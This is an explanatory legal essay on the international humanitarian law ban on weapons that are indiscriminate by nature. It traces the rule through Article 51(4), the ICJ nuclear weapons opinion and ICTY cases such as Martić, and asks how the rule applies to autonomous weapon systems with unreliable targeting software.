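# When an AI system is too unreliable to deploy at all: the law on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature

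## The rule against weapons that are indiscriminate by nature

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. It limits whom the warring parties may attack and what they may attack with. One of its rules bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning weapons that no user can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects no user can limit as the law requires. Diplomats often call these weapons "inherently indiscriminate", and lawyers use "unlawful per se" for any weapon that the law bans outright. The ban applies regardless of the user's intent, so a commander who launches such a weapon at an enemy headquarters breaks the law even if the headquarters is a lawful target and the only thing the commander wants to destroy.

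The rule developed around rockets, mines and biological weapons. For more than a decade, governments have also been arguing about weapons that use sensors and software to pick their own targets. These can fail in a way that a rocket cannot, because the munition may fly exactly where the software sends it after the software has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier. Any machine will make some errors of that kind, as any soldier will. The question is whether a machine can be so unreliable that using it is wrong even when its user means to hit only lawful targets, and whether the rule helps identify the point at which that happens. If it does, the same reasoning might apply to AI systems that are not weapons.

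### An unlawful weapon and an unlawful use

In its casebook for teachers of international humanitarian law (IHL), the International Committee of the Red Cross sets out the rules on fighting, starting with weapons. A party to a conflict may use only weapons and tactics that IHL does not prohibit, and it may directly target only combatants and other fighters, civilians taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Whether a weapon is lawful is therefore a separate question that comes before whether the target is lawful.

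According to *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the principle of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. They must also spare combatants who are out of the fight because they are wounded, sick or trying to surrender. Some objects, such as warships and military radars, are military objectives by nature. Others become military objectives through use. A school, for example, becomes one when a mortar team moves in, and may become a civilian object again when the team leaves.

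The principle of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Civilians will therefore sometimes die in lawful attacks, but commanders must weigh those deaths in advance. Attackers must also take precautions, above all doing everything feasible to verify that the target is what they believe it to be. When the U.S. Department of Defense announced an update to its *Law of War Manual*, it described a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

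All these duties fall on people making a particular attack, whereas the rule on weapons applies to the weapon itself. A soldier can point a rifle at one enemy fighter and hit that fighter, or empty the magazine into a crowded market. The shooting in the market is a crime, but nobody takes it as a reason to scrap rifles, because the fault lies in what the soldier did. Suppose instead that an air force accurately drops a biological weapon on an isolated barracks, which is a lawful target. Anyone infected who leaves can then spread the disease beyond the barracks. According to the ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, such a weapon escapes its launcher's control after release, may strike combatants and civilians alike, and necessarily creates a risk of excessive civilian casualties. The air force could not have removed that risk through more skill or better intentions.

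The market shooting is an unlawful use of a lawful weapon. Lawyers call an attack indiscriminate when the attacker fails to aim at anything in particular. Townley (2017), in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future*, gives the example of an artillery shell that a crew fires blindly. The crew could have aimed the howitzer at a specific target but chose not to. The biological weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and no crew may lawfully use it.

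IHL restricts some weapons only in certain situations instead of banning them outright. For example, aircraft may not drop incendiary bombs on a military objective within a concentration of civilians (ICRC 2017). The general ban on indiscriminate weapons also differs from treaties that outlaw weapons by name, such as those on anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and chemical weapons. A named ban is easy to apply, since one need only identify the weapon, but as a treaty rule it binds only the states that join. The general ban applies whether or not a state has signed a treaty, and it covers weapons that nobody had thought of when states agreed to it. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when its government used chemical weapons, but President Obama said in September 2013 that this violated the laws of war. Townley reads that statement as a claim that the ban on chemical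 weapons came from IHL itself as well as from the treaty.

No treaty yet specifically bans unreliable targeting software, so whether it is prohibited depends largely on the wording of the general ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.

### Article 51(4): aim and effects

The main written source of the rule is Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplemented the Geneva Conventions with most of the written rules protecting civilians from attack. States adopted the article by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. France cast the only vote against, complaining that paragraph 4 was so complex that it would hamper a country defending itself against an invader. France later ratified the Protocol without entering a reservation to that paragraph.

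Paragraph 4 defines three kinds of indiscriminate attack. Sub-paragraph (a) covers attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, such as a shell fired blindly. Sub-paragraph (b) covers attacks with a weapon or tactic (a "means" or "method" in the treaty's terms) that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". Sub-paragraph (c) covers attacks with a weapon or tactic whose effects "cannot be limited" as the law requires. Under the paragraph's closing words, all three kinds are of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction.

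Lawyers in doubt about a clause of the Protocol usually turn to the ICRC's *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*, which Pilloud, de Preux and colleagues based on the text and the negotiating record. In that record, the committee that handled the article reported general agreement that a proper definition of indiscriminate attacks had to include all three kinds.

Sub-paragraph (b) concerns aim, and its wording matters for machines that make mistakes. "Cannot" refers to the weapon's capacity. Every weapon misses sometimes, so a miss alone does not show that a weapon cannot be directed. "Directed" has to mean more than pointed, since a crew can point anything; the weapon must have a reasonable prospect of hitting what its user aims at. "Specific" means that hitting the general area is not enough. Article 51 reinforces this last point elsewhere. The ICRC's glossary entry *Indiscriminate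 attacks* lists among the forbidden attacks a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one.

Townley's example of a weapon that nobody can aim is a bomb carried by a balloon, because the wind determines where it lands. A missile with a poor guidance system is a harder case, because its crew chooses a target and the missile goes roughly that way. Crimes of War, a reference work on the subject, lists the Scud ballistic missile among the weapons that users cannot direct at specific military objectives. The classification makes sense if the target is a ministry in the middle of a capital, but it makes less sense if the target is an isolated airfield several kilometres long, at which the same missile seems directable. The wording of the clause does not settle which kind of target to assume.

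Sub-paragraph (c) concerns a weapon's effects. A weapon can hit its target precisely and still fail this test, as biological weapons do. The clause refers to limits "as required" by the law but does not set any. In its definition of indiscriminate attacks, the ICRC says the clause rests on a logical argument that weapons should be prohibited if their users cannot limit their effects as the law requires. It acknowledges that this argument leaves open what the limits are. It therefore looks to what states have treated as forbidden, and finds weapons whose effects are uncontrollable in time and space and likely to strike military and civilian objects without distinction.

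The clause on effects also has less support in later treaties. The two mine protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or have indiscriminate effects, copy the rest of the definition but omit this clause. However, no state has proposed a rival definition, and many military manuals contain all or part of this one, including manuals from states that never joined Additional Protocol I.

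### How a rule about attacks became a rule about weapons

Article 51(4), which Crimes of War's *Art 51* reproduces, prohibits indiscriminate attacks and lists the kinds of attack that count as indiscriminate, but it does not ban any weapon. Diakonia, a Swedish organisation that teaches IHL, points out that the Protocol's one express rule on weapons as such is Article 35, which prohibits weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. That rule mainly protects soldiers. A weapon that kills quickly and cleanly does not obviously violate it, even if it also kills bystanders.

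The rule against indiscriminate weapons is an inference from Article 51(4), which forbids any attack with a weapon that its user cannot direct. If nobody can ever direct a weapon, every attack with it is forbidden, so the weapon itself is, for practical purposes, forbidden.

The ICRC recorded this conclusion in its 2005 study of customary law. Customary law consists of rules that states consistently follow and accept as binding, so it applies even to states that have not signed the relevant treaty. Rule 71 of the study, as quoted in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, prohibits "the use of weapons which are by nature indiscriminate". Rule 12 repeats the three-part definition from Article 51(4), and in its notes to that rule the ICRC says that Rule 71 is based on the part about aim. Both rules apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

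In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the prohibition of weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets an "intransgressible" principle of customary law. It also observed that humanitarian law had banned some weapons very early because of their indiscriminate effect. That year, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered whether the prohibition covered cluster bombs when it reviewed the indictment in the Martić case.

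The rule was inferred from the ban on indiscriminate attacks, and that inference holds only if the weapon can *never* be directed at a military objective. If some crews can direct a weapon in some places, some attacks with it will be lawful, and Article 51(4) already prohibits the unlawful ones without a ban on the weapon itself. Anyone who wants Rule 71 to cover more than a few unusual weapons has to explain why "never" should mean something looser, such as "not in the way armies will really use it". Most of the later disagreement about the rule is about how strictly to read "never".

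Sources also differ on what the rule covers. The notes to Rule 12 trace it only to the clause on aim. Yet when the ICRC applies the rule to modern weapons, it includes uncontrollable effects as well, as do most other authorities. Otherwise the rule would leave out biological weapons, which would be odd. Bruun and colleagues go further and treat the bans on indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate uses as two aspects of a single prohibition. That is probably the most accurate description of how the law developed, but it makes it easier to forget that only the ban on indiscriminate weapons can prohibit a weapon before anyone has fired it.

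### The American definition

The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, so its view of the rule is some evidence of what states accept apart from the treaty. The *Law of War Manual*, first issued in June 2015 and updated three times since, is the Department of Defense's authoritative legal guidance for its personnel. Under the test in the 2015 edition, as quoted by Townley, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its use "necessarily violates the principles of distinction and proportionality". The Manual explains this to mean that one would expect the weapon's use to be illegal in all circumstances, and adds that few weapons have met this description.

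This definition follows the inference from Article 51(4) faithfully and takes "never" literally. It also fills the gap in the clause on effects by naming proportionality as the limit, so a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if it would always cause excessive civilian harm, however carefully its user picked the target.

This test is very permissive. Townley argues that most weapons pass it because one can imagine some lawful use for them, such as an attack on a military barracks in a desert with no civilians for miles. Incendiary weapons can start fires that spread out of control, but an army can also use them in ways that keep the fire contained. Even old-fashioned landmines, which explode under whoever steps on them, could have lawfully limited effects if soldiers marked the minefield and used it as a barrier against an approaching enemy. In Townley's account, only balloon-borne bombs, biological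 weapons, and the poisoning of foodstuffs fail the test.

If a weapon is indiscriminate by nature only when it has no lawful use, the rule will cover very little software. A target-recognition system that is wrong half the time could still be used lawfully against a lone tank in an empty desert. The ICRC reads the rule more strictly, requiring that a weapon be capable of lawful use in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. On that reading, the desert example matters only if the army plans to fight there.

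### Judging a weapon without judging the commander

The rule on attacks already forbids every indiscriminate use of a weapon, but a separate rule on weapons is useful partly because of the evidence each requires. To show that an attack was indiscriminate, an investigator usually has to know what the attacker was aiming at, and armed forces seldom release that information. Townley describes this difficulty in the bombing of Aleppo, where it seemed absurd to outsiders that nobody could call the devastation indiscriminate, but the traditional law required facts about targeting that only the attackers had. A rule on weapons avoids this problem because an outsider who knows how far a rocket scatters can assess the rocket without knowing anything about the officer who ordered its launch.

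Townley writes that public discussion now uses "indiscriminate" loosely, for any attack with a crude weapon in a city or any attack that kills many civilians. He warns that if the law cannot give quicker and clearer answers, people will start to judge attacks purely by their results or to ban whole classes of weapons that have legitimate uses. His worry about results is reasonable, since a careful attack can end in disaster and a reckless one can hit nothing. It is a weaker objection to judging weapons by their results, because testing can establish what a weapon does over many firings, so the judgment need not rest on a single outcome.

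The other part of the answer is that a criminal charge of indiscriminate targeting depends on what the attacker knew and believed at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic on the charge arising from his scorched-earth tactics, because in his position he could have concluded that the circumstances permitted them. A commander who sends out a faulty autonomous weapon in good faith, believing the manufacturer's figures, would have a similar defence. Townley notes that such a commander might be reckless but would rarely have meant to hit the wrong target, and that the machine has no state of mind for a court to examine. Lawyers disagree about whether a court could convict the programmer instead. Criminal trials are therefore an unpromising way to keep unreliable machines off the battlefield, whereas a state can breach a duty not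 to use the weapon without anyone having had a guilty mind.

### Autonomous weapon systems

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. That is the definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, and others differ from it only in wording. The Pentagon's own directive, which a paper before the CCW GGE (2019) quotes, describes a weapon that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". (The GGE is the Group of Governmental Experts through which states have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2017, under the CCW.)

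Someone gives an autonomous weapon a target profile, which is a stored description such as a shape, a heat signature, a radar signature or a speed and direction of travel. Once activated, the weapon fires when its sensors detect something that matches the profile. The person who activated it did not choose that particular target and probably did not know when or where the strike would happen. None of this requires artificial intelligence. By the ICRC's definition, a landmine is an autonomous weapon system with "pressure from above" as its target profile.

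Two weapons already in service differ in how likely they are to mistake a civilian object for a target. A close-in weapon system is a rapid-firing gun that a warship carries as a last defence against incoming missiles. In automatic mode it detects fast objects on a threatening course and shoots at them, because a human would react too slowly, but an operator watches and can cancel the firing. Very few civilian objects at sea behave like an attacking missile, so the target profile is narrow and the risk of confusion is small. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area, searches for a target and dives onto it. Many leave the choice of target to a human operator, but some can match an object to a target profile and attack it on their own. A loitering munition searching for armoured vehicles over farmland has to distinguish them from tractors, lorries and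 school buses, in rain and smoke, while the enemy tries to deceive it.

The definition excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target a person has already picked. It also excludes decision-support software, which recommends targets or ranks options but leaves the strike to a person. This boundary is a little artificial, since a person who approves every recommendation adds little judgement, but the diplomatic discussions use it.

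Most autonomous weapon systems today resemble the ship's gun more than the loitering munition. According to the ICRC, armies typically use them against targets like missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator supervising. So it would be hard to argue that all autonomous weapon systems are indiscriminate by nature. Townley gives the examples of weapons that operate undersea, against an isolated tank formation, or against other machines. The paper before the CCW group goes further and describes how an autonomous function could help carry out a commander's wishes more accurately and reliably. Deciding which systems fail the test requires looking at how they go wrong.

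The ICRC divides the performance of such a weapon into four parts. The target profile must describe only military objectives, the sensor must detect the relevant features accurately, the software or fuse must trigger the strike correctly on the information it receives, and the munition must hit what the system selected. The loitering munition over farmland could fail at any of these, even if the earlier parts worked. Its profile might be so broad that it fits a combine harvester, its camera might be poor at dusk, its software might confuse two similar outlines, or its warhead might land forty metres off.

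The older law of weapons was concerned almost entirely with that last failure. With an unguided rocket, being unable to direct it means being unable to land it in the right place. An autonomous weapon system can place its warhead within a metre of the target it selected and still be impossible to direct in any useful sense, because the error can occur earlier, in selecting the target. Townley distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In one, soldiers hit a civilian building with a precise weapon because they relied on bad information that they should have checked. In the other, they drop an unguided bomb from high altitude at a military target some distance away and hit the civilian building by accident. He regards the two as conceptually distinct because only the second arises from the weapon and the way the attackers used it. In an autonomous weapon system, however, the bad information is inside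 the weapon. A mistake once attributed to the intelligence officer can therefore, at least arguably, be attributed to the weapon, and the ICRC accordingly treats reliability in selecting targets as critical to whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature.

There is also a dispute over the word "specific" in Article 51(4), which Bruun and colleagues found both at a workshop of 27 legal experts in Stockholm in November 2022 and in government statements. Some argue that a class of targets, such as enemy tanks of a certain type, is specific enough. Others argue that for autonomous weapon systems a "specific military objective" has to mean one particular target. The stricter view would ban almost any weapon that searches for its own targets, however few errors it made, because its user never picks out an individual target. Under the looser view, such weapons are not ruled out from the start,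 and the question is how dependably they keep to their class of targets. Unreliability therefore matters here only if something like the looser view is right. Navies already use close-in guns that nobody seriously proposes to outlaw, which suggests that most states accept that view.

The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a negotiating draft dated 18 December 2025, would extend the old formula to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). It would prohibit in all circumstances the use of those that are "inherently indiscriminate" or "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL". The draft also affirms that IHL places its obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, not on machines. If states adopt wording like this, someone will have to decide whether a given system meets the description.

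### What a usable test has to supply

Deciding whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature first requires deciding what counts as the weapon. This is obvious for a rifle, but for an autonomous weapon system it could be the munition alone, the munition and its software, or both together with a particular target profile. The ICRC counts the design of the target profile as part of the system's performance, which favours the last option. On that view, an aircraft searching for military radars might pass the test while an identical aircraft searching for people on foot would fail, and a software update could create a new weapon for legal purposes.

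The test must also specify the circumstances of use, because a machine's reliability depends on them. A system may be reliable at noon but not at night, or against tanks in the open but not against tanks parked beside a hospital. The ICRC adds that hacking, spoofing and other enemy countermeasures make a system less reliable in war than in peacetime. If the test counts every imaginable circumstance, as the American definition seems to allow, almost any weapon passes, because it could be used in an empty desert with no civilians nearby.

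The rule also needs a threshold, because real weapons range from very accurate to hopelessly inaccurate and the treaty sets no point in that range at which a weapon "cannot be directed". In a June 2015 paper on explosive weapons in towns, which Townley quotes, the ICRC listed the acceptable degree of accuracy among the matters that needed clarifying. For software, a single figure may not be enough even if states could agree on one. The danger depends on the system's error profile, meaning how often it errs, in which conditions, against whom, and whether its errors occur together. A system that attacks a wrong target in one strike out of a hundred, at random, is dangerous in a different way from one that attacks every bus of a particular model but otherwise makes no errors.

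People can apply the test only with the information they can get, which depends on their role. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons before fielding them, and the reviewers may have test results but can only guess at battlefield conditions. The commander knows the battlefield but has to take the software largely on trust. Courts and human rights investigators, who come in afterwards, often have neither the test data nor the system's records and have to judge the weapon from what it hit.

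## What courts have decided about inaccurate weapons

Courts have seldom had to decide whether a weapon is too inaccurate to use. Criminal courts try people for particular attacks, so a weapon's accuracy is usually one fact among many. The International Court of Justice has addressed the rule on weapons mainly in connection with nuclear arms. No judges in the cases below held that inaccuracy alone made a weapon unlawful in all circumstances. They found weapons indiscriminate at a particular range or against a particular city, and they treated inaccuracy as evidence of what the person who ordered the attack meant to hit.

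### The nuclear weapons opinion of 1996

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court answered on 8 July 1996 with an advisory opinion, which binds no state but carries weight as a statement of the law. By eleven votes to three, the International Court of Justice (1996) held that neither treaty nor custom contained a comprehensive prohibition of nuclear weapons as such. With no specific ban to apply, it had to use the general rules of IHL, which also determine whether unreliable targeting software is lawful.

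The Court held that states must never attack civilians and must "consequently never use weapons that are incapable of distinguishing" between civilian and military targets. It derived the ban on weapons from the ban on attacks, the same inference that lawyers draw from Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I. The Court did not need the Protocol, because it held that customary rules already covered every means of combat, including weapons not yet invented when those rules took shape. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States told the Court they accepted that these rules applied to nuclear weapons. A government would therefore find it hard to argue that autonomous weapons are too new for the rule to cover.

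The Court's phrase does not literally apply to ordinary weapons, because the person holding a rifle, not the rifle itself, distinguishes between a soldier and a farmer. The judges must have meant weapons that leave their users unable to make the distinction. The phrase can be literally true or false of an autonomous weapon system, because its software sorts what it detects into targets and everything else. The Court did not say how well a weapon or its user has to distinguish.

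In applying the rule, the Court considered two opposed arguments. The United Kingdom argued that some uses would kill few civilians, such as firing a low-yield nuclear weapon at warships on the high seas or at troops in sparsely populated country. Other states replied that the blast, heat and radiation could never be confined to military targets. The Court accepted neither argument. It said that no state defending limited use had specified the circumstances that would justify it, or had dealt with the danger that a small strike would escalate into a large one. But it also could not conclude with certainty that every use would break the law, even though such use seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with it.

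The Court formally concluded, in paragraph 105(2)E, that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to IHL, but that it could not say whether doing so would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and President Bedjaoui's casting vote decided the matter.

The vote was less close than it looks, because three of the seven judges who voted against, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, thought that a comprehensive ban already existed. Koroma (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma*, called the finding on extreme self-defence unsustainable under existing law. IPPNW (2023), a physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons, therefore counts the vote on general illegality as "in effect, ten to four", and adds that one of the four, Judge Oda, mainly objected to the Court taking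 the case. That count is fair, but it shows wide agreement only that most uses would be unlawful, not that the weapon is indiscriminate by nature.

The Court's opinion on nuclear weapons is much more about their effects than their aim. Nobody's case depended on nuclear missiles missing their targets, and the judges set no standard of accuracy. The way the Court handled proof is still relevant to inaccurate weapons. A vaguely described lawful use did not persuade it that nuclear weapons were sometimes lawful, but the possibility of such a use kept it from condemning them in all circumstances. The example of a warship on the high seas served the same purpose as the empty desert in arguments about landmines and software, since both are places with few civilians where the weapon might be used lawfully. On the same reasoning, an opponent of an autonomous weapon who asked the Court for a total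 ban would have to rule out every such case.

### Judge Higgins's narrower test

Rosalyn Higgins (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*, objected that the Court had listed the principles of international humanitarian law and then announced a result without applying the principles to reach it. She did not know what the Court meant by "generally". The word might refer to the number of cases or to some types of nuclear weapon, or it might hint at exceptions the Court had not described. In her view, humanitarian law sets requirements for conduct and is badly suited to giving general answers about kinds of weapon.

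Higgins then tried to define the requirement on weapons, which experts had disagreed about since the 1970s. One view, from a 1973 report that the ICRC published, is that a weapon is indiscriminate if armies commonly use it in a way that strikes civilians and combatants alike. The other, discussed at a 1974 conference of government experts in Lucerne, is that the test is whether a user can employ the weapon "with sufficient or with predictable accuracy" against the chosen target, given the weapon's effects in time and space. Higgins thought the debate unresolved, but she concluded that on either view the law bans a weapon outright if no user can aim it "at a military objective only, even if collateral harm occurs".

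The last five words most likely mean that civilian deaths around a properly chosen target do not by themselves make the weapon unlawful, but count in the proportionality assessment instead. This makes her test narrower than one based on the number of civilian deaths. It also keeps the ban on indiscriminate weapons separate from the rule on excessive harm, though she said the two already overlapped. A strict reading might even permit a biological weapon that an air force dropped accurately on an isolated barracks. She probably did not intend that, because the Lucerne wording she quoted covers a weapon's effects over time as well as where it lands.

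Higgins also insisted on judging each type of weapon separately, because nuclear weapons differ in their effects. If a specific one could not distinguish between civilian and military targets, its use would be unlawful. She would find the whole class unlawful only if no type in it could ever be used lawfully anywhere. By the same reasoning, a court would have to examine a particular munition with particular software, because autonomous weapons vary at least as much as nuclear weapons do.

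Her dissent is not binding, but its formula is easier to work with than the majority's, partly because it keeps the two adjectives from Lucerne, "sufficient" and "predictable". An old rocket that scatters over a kilometre every time has predictable accuracy but may not have sufficient accuracy. Software that picks the right target 99 times in 100 but fails in conditions nobody foresaw might have sufficient accuracy on average without being predictable. The "or" between the adjectives leaves it unclear whether a weapon needs both.

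### The Orkan rockets at Zagreb

Courts usually lack test data on a weapon, but the judges who tried Milan Martić had some. Martić was president of the Republic of Serbian Krajina, a breakaway Serb territory inside Croatia. On 1 May 1995 Croatian forces launched an offensive in Western Slavonia, and the Krajina army moved a unit armed with M-87 Orkan rockets to within about 50 kilometres of Zagreb. The next morning, without warning, rockets struck the city centre, a school building and the airport, killing five people and injuring 160. A second salvo at midday on 3 May killed two more people and injured 54.

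The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the UN court for crimes in the wars there, gave its trial judgment on 12 June 2007. According to an army report of 2 May, the crews had fired at the Ministry of Defence, the Presidential Palace and Plešo airport. The ICTY (2007) found that, of these three targets, they had hit only the airport, where one bomblet landed in a car park.

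The judges described the Orkan as an unguided rocket that armies mainly use against soldiers and armoured vehicles. Each rocket fired at Zagreb carried 288 bomblets, and each bomblet held 420 pellets, three millimetres across, that could kill at ten metres. A rocket opens 800 to 1,000 metres above the ground and scatters its bomblets over about two hectares. Its maximum range is 50 kilometres, and the crews fired from between 47 and 51 kilometres away. Near that limit, a rocket can open about 1,000 metres off target in any direction.

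An expert witness, Jožef Poje, calculated the error from the rocket's firing tables. For a range of 49 kilometres he gave an ellipse measuring 972 by 1,032 metres. The trial judgment can be read as giving the full width and length, but the appeal judges treated the figures as distances from the centre to the edge, which fits the error of 1,000 metres in any direction. That ellipse covers about 3.15 square kilometres (π × 0.972 × 1.032). A witness put the Ministry of Defence complex at 300 by 400 metres, or 0.12 square kilometres, which is less than 4 per cent of the ellipse. Rockets tend to bunch towards the middle of the ellipse, so somewhat more than 4 per cent of those aimed at the complex would open over it, but most would still open over the surrounding streets.

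On that evidence, the judges held that the Orkan could not hit specific targets because of its characteristics and "the firing range in this specific instance". They called it an indiscriminate weapon whose use in densely populated areas such as Zagreb would cause severe casualties. They said it was irrelevant whether the city contained military targets.

The judges based their holding on the range and the city as well as the rocket, though some of their wording reads like a verdict on the weapon itself. They recognised that the rocket's error grows with distance, and they assumed it had an ordinary military use against troops and vehicles. Nothing they said would stop an army from firing Orkans at an armoured brigade spread across open country. Poje's objection was also to the rocket's use in populated areas.

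Martić appealed, arguing that the Orkan was precise even at its maximum range. He cited a memorandum by UN military observers that gave a typical error of 180 by 165 metres. In its appeal judgment of 8 October, the ICTY (2008) rejected the figure because the memorandum did not explain how it was calculated or for what range. The judges added that even an error of that size would hardly make the trial finding unreasonable.

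That remark is surprising, because an ellipse of 180 by 165 metres covers less than ten hectares even if the figures are distances from the centre, and the ministry complex is larger than that. A rocket that accurate could usually open above the ministry. The remark is weak support for a rule that an error of under 200 metres makes a rocket indiscriminate in a city. The appeal judges were asking only whether a reasonable trial chamber could have reached the finding, which is a more lenient test than whether the finding was right. They were also dealing with a cluster warhead, which spreads bomblets over a further two hectares wherever it opens. The trial chamber in the later Gotovina case did adopt an explicit 200-metre standard for artillery, but the appeal judges in that case rejected it.

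The appeal judges upheld the finding in a narrower form, saying that the Orkan was incapable of hitting specific targets "in the circumstances of the case". They dismissed two other defence arguments as irrelevant, one about whether the Krajina army had a better rocket available and the other that many other armies had similar weapons. The second argument would have mattered a good deal if the judges had been deciding whether the Orkan was unlawful everywhere, because widespread possession by states is evidence of what states accept, but they were deciding only about its use against Zagreb.

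The tribunal had reviewed the same attack eleven years earlier, while Martić was still at large. Under Rule 61 of its procedure, judges could review an indictment in open court without the accused and issue an international arrest warrant if the charges seemed reasonable. The ICRC's *Rule 61 Decision*, a casebook chapter, reprints part of the 1996 ruling, in which the judges observed that no formal provision forbade cluster bombs in armed conflict. They cited the ban on means of combat that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, but they did not classify the Orkan as one.

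Iain Bonomy, a Scottish judge who had sat on the tribunal, reports in *Principles of Distinction and Protection at the ICTY* (2013) that the judges in the 1996 Rule 61 decision treated the use of the Orkan as evidence that Martić meant to attack civilians. They relied on four facts: the rocket was inaccurate, it landed where there were no military objectives nearby, it carried an antipersonnel warhead, and Martić had indicated that he intended to attack the city as such. In the 2007 trial judgment, the presence of military targets made no difference, because the judges thought that no crew could have hit them from that distance. Measurements of the rocket's inaccuracy allowed the trial judgment to rely on it much more heavily than the Rule 61 decision did.

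The casebook asks students whether Orkans are inherently indiscriminate or were indiscriminate only in this case, and whether the reason was the cluster warhead or the rocket's poor aim. The judgments do not separate these two causes. That gap matters for a weapon made of several parts, any of which can fail, because a reviewer who learned only that the Orkan was indiscriminate at Zagreb would not know whether to replace its bomblets or its guidance.

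### Improvised bombs in Bosnia

The Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo attached rockets to aircraft bombs and fired them at the city from the ground. Each bomb carried 100 to 250 kilograms of explosive, either TNT or a fuel-air mixture whose blast wave destroyed internal organs. The tribunal that tried the corps's commander, Dragomir Milošević, gave its judgment in December 2007. According to the judgment, as quoted by Bonomy, a crew could direct one of these bombs only at a general area and could not control it after launch. One military expert thought it could land as much as a kilometre from its target. Others described the bombs as completely inaccurate and blamed the crews for mounting the rockets unprofessionally.

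The defence argued that the Bosnian army was on the offensive in the area and that the intensity of the fighting justified the weapon, but the judges disagreed. They accepted that some military personnel were present during one strike near the city's television building, but still treated it as an attack on a civilian area because so many civilian buildings stood close to the point of impact.

Some of this evidence comes closer to condemning a weapon outright than anything in Martić. There were no firing tables for a range at which the bomb would have been more accurate, and witnesses said that the bombs served no military purpose. If that is true in every setting, the modified air bomb is indiscriminate by nature on almost any definition. But the judges only had to decide whether Milošević's corps had attacked and terrorised the people of Sarajevo, and they wrote about the bomb's indiscriminate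 nature in the course of deciding that. Nobody asked them whether the same bomb would have been lawful against a large, isolated ammunition depot.

In both the Sarajevo and Zagreb cases, the error was on the order of a kilometre and the target was a city. The judges did not set a kilometre as the threshold, nor did they consider whether an error of half a kilometre would have been acceptable. The appeal judges' remark about 180 metres suggests that it might not have been.

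The tribunal also dealt with a weapon whose accuracy nobody had measured. In July 1993 Bosnian Croat forces fired "baby bombs", home-made mortars with irregular flight paths, into Stari Vitez, the Muslim quarter of Vitez in central Bosnia. The judges who tried the forces' commander, Tihomir Blaškić, called the bombs blind weapons. They inferred from the choice of weapon that the attackers had wanted to harm Muslim civilians.

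The appeal judges overturned this conclusion in 2004. They said that nobody had known of baby bombs as a means of attack before that day, so Blaškić could not have been aware of the risk that his units would use them against civilians. They noted evidence that his forces were fighting an armed enemy at the time, and that the forces expected few casualties because they knew the civilians were sheltering in basements. The appeal judges said they did not need to decide whether using baby bombs was illegal "in general terms". They also thought that the evidence cast doubt on the trial judges' method of inferring illegality from the damage the bombs did. This is a reason for caution about judging a weapon purely from what it hit on one occasion, but it does not stop a court from relying on results over many firings.

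### Inaccuracy as evidence of intent

The rule on indiscriminate weapons applies whatever the user intends, but in most of these cases the judges discussed a weapon's inaccuracy to decide what someone had intended. This was mainly because the tribunal's statute, which let it punish violations of the laws of war, did not list the use of an inaccurate weapon as a crime. The weapons it named were poisonous ones and those "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering". Prosecutors therefore charged attacks on civilians, which required proof that the accused had wilfully made civilians the object of the attack, and the rocket's inaccuracy was used as evidence on that question.

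In Martić, the judges reasoned roughly that the accused fired a weapon at a city knowing it could not hit any particular building there. He therefore cannot have been aiming at the ministry, and must have been content to hit the city and the people in it. On this basis, the trial judges found that Martić had wilfully made the civilians of Zagreb the object of the attack, and the appeal judges agreed that a court may infer a direct attack on civilians from the use of an indiscriminate weapon. He was sentenced to 35 years for this and many other crimes, and the appeal judges confirmed the sentence, according to IWPR, a news organisation that covered the trial.

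These findings depended on whether the accused knew the weapon was inaccurate. Martić claimed that he lacked the military expertise to understand what an Orkan rocket would do. The judges rejected this because he was commander-in-chief, had threatened Zagreb with rockets in October 1994, and, according to a UN envoy, had spoken of rocket attacks that would leave 100,000 people dead. The media had also covered the results of the first salvo before anyone fired the second. Blaškić avoided the equivalent finding because nobody could show that he knew how baby bombs would behave.

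In the case of Stanislav Galić, an earlier commander of the forces around Sarajevo, the tribunal's appeal judges said that indiscriminate attacks may qualify as direct attacks on civilians but do not automatically count as such. The Case Matrix Network, which catalogues the kinds of evidence that international criminal courts have used, lists the use of a weapon that is hard to guide as a sign that an attacker meant to hit civilians. It also lists equipment that makes accurate fire easier, as a sign that the attacker could see whom he was shooting at. Attackers can most easily claim an honest mistake when their weapons are moderately accurate, because a sniper with a good sight who hits a child on a bicycle has trouble claiming one, and so does an officer who launches an unguided rocket at a city centre.

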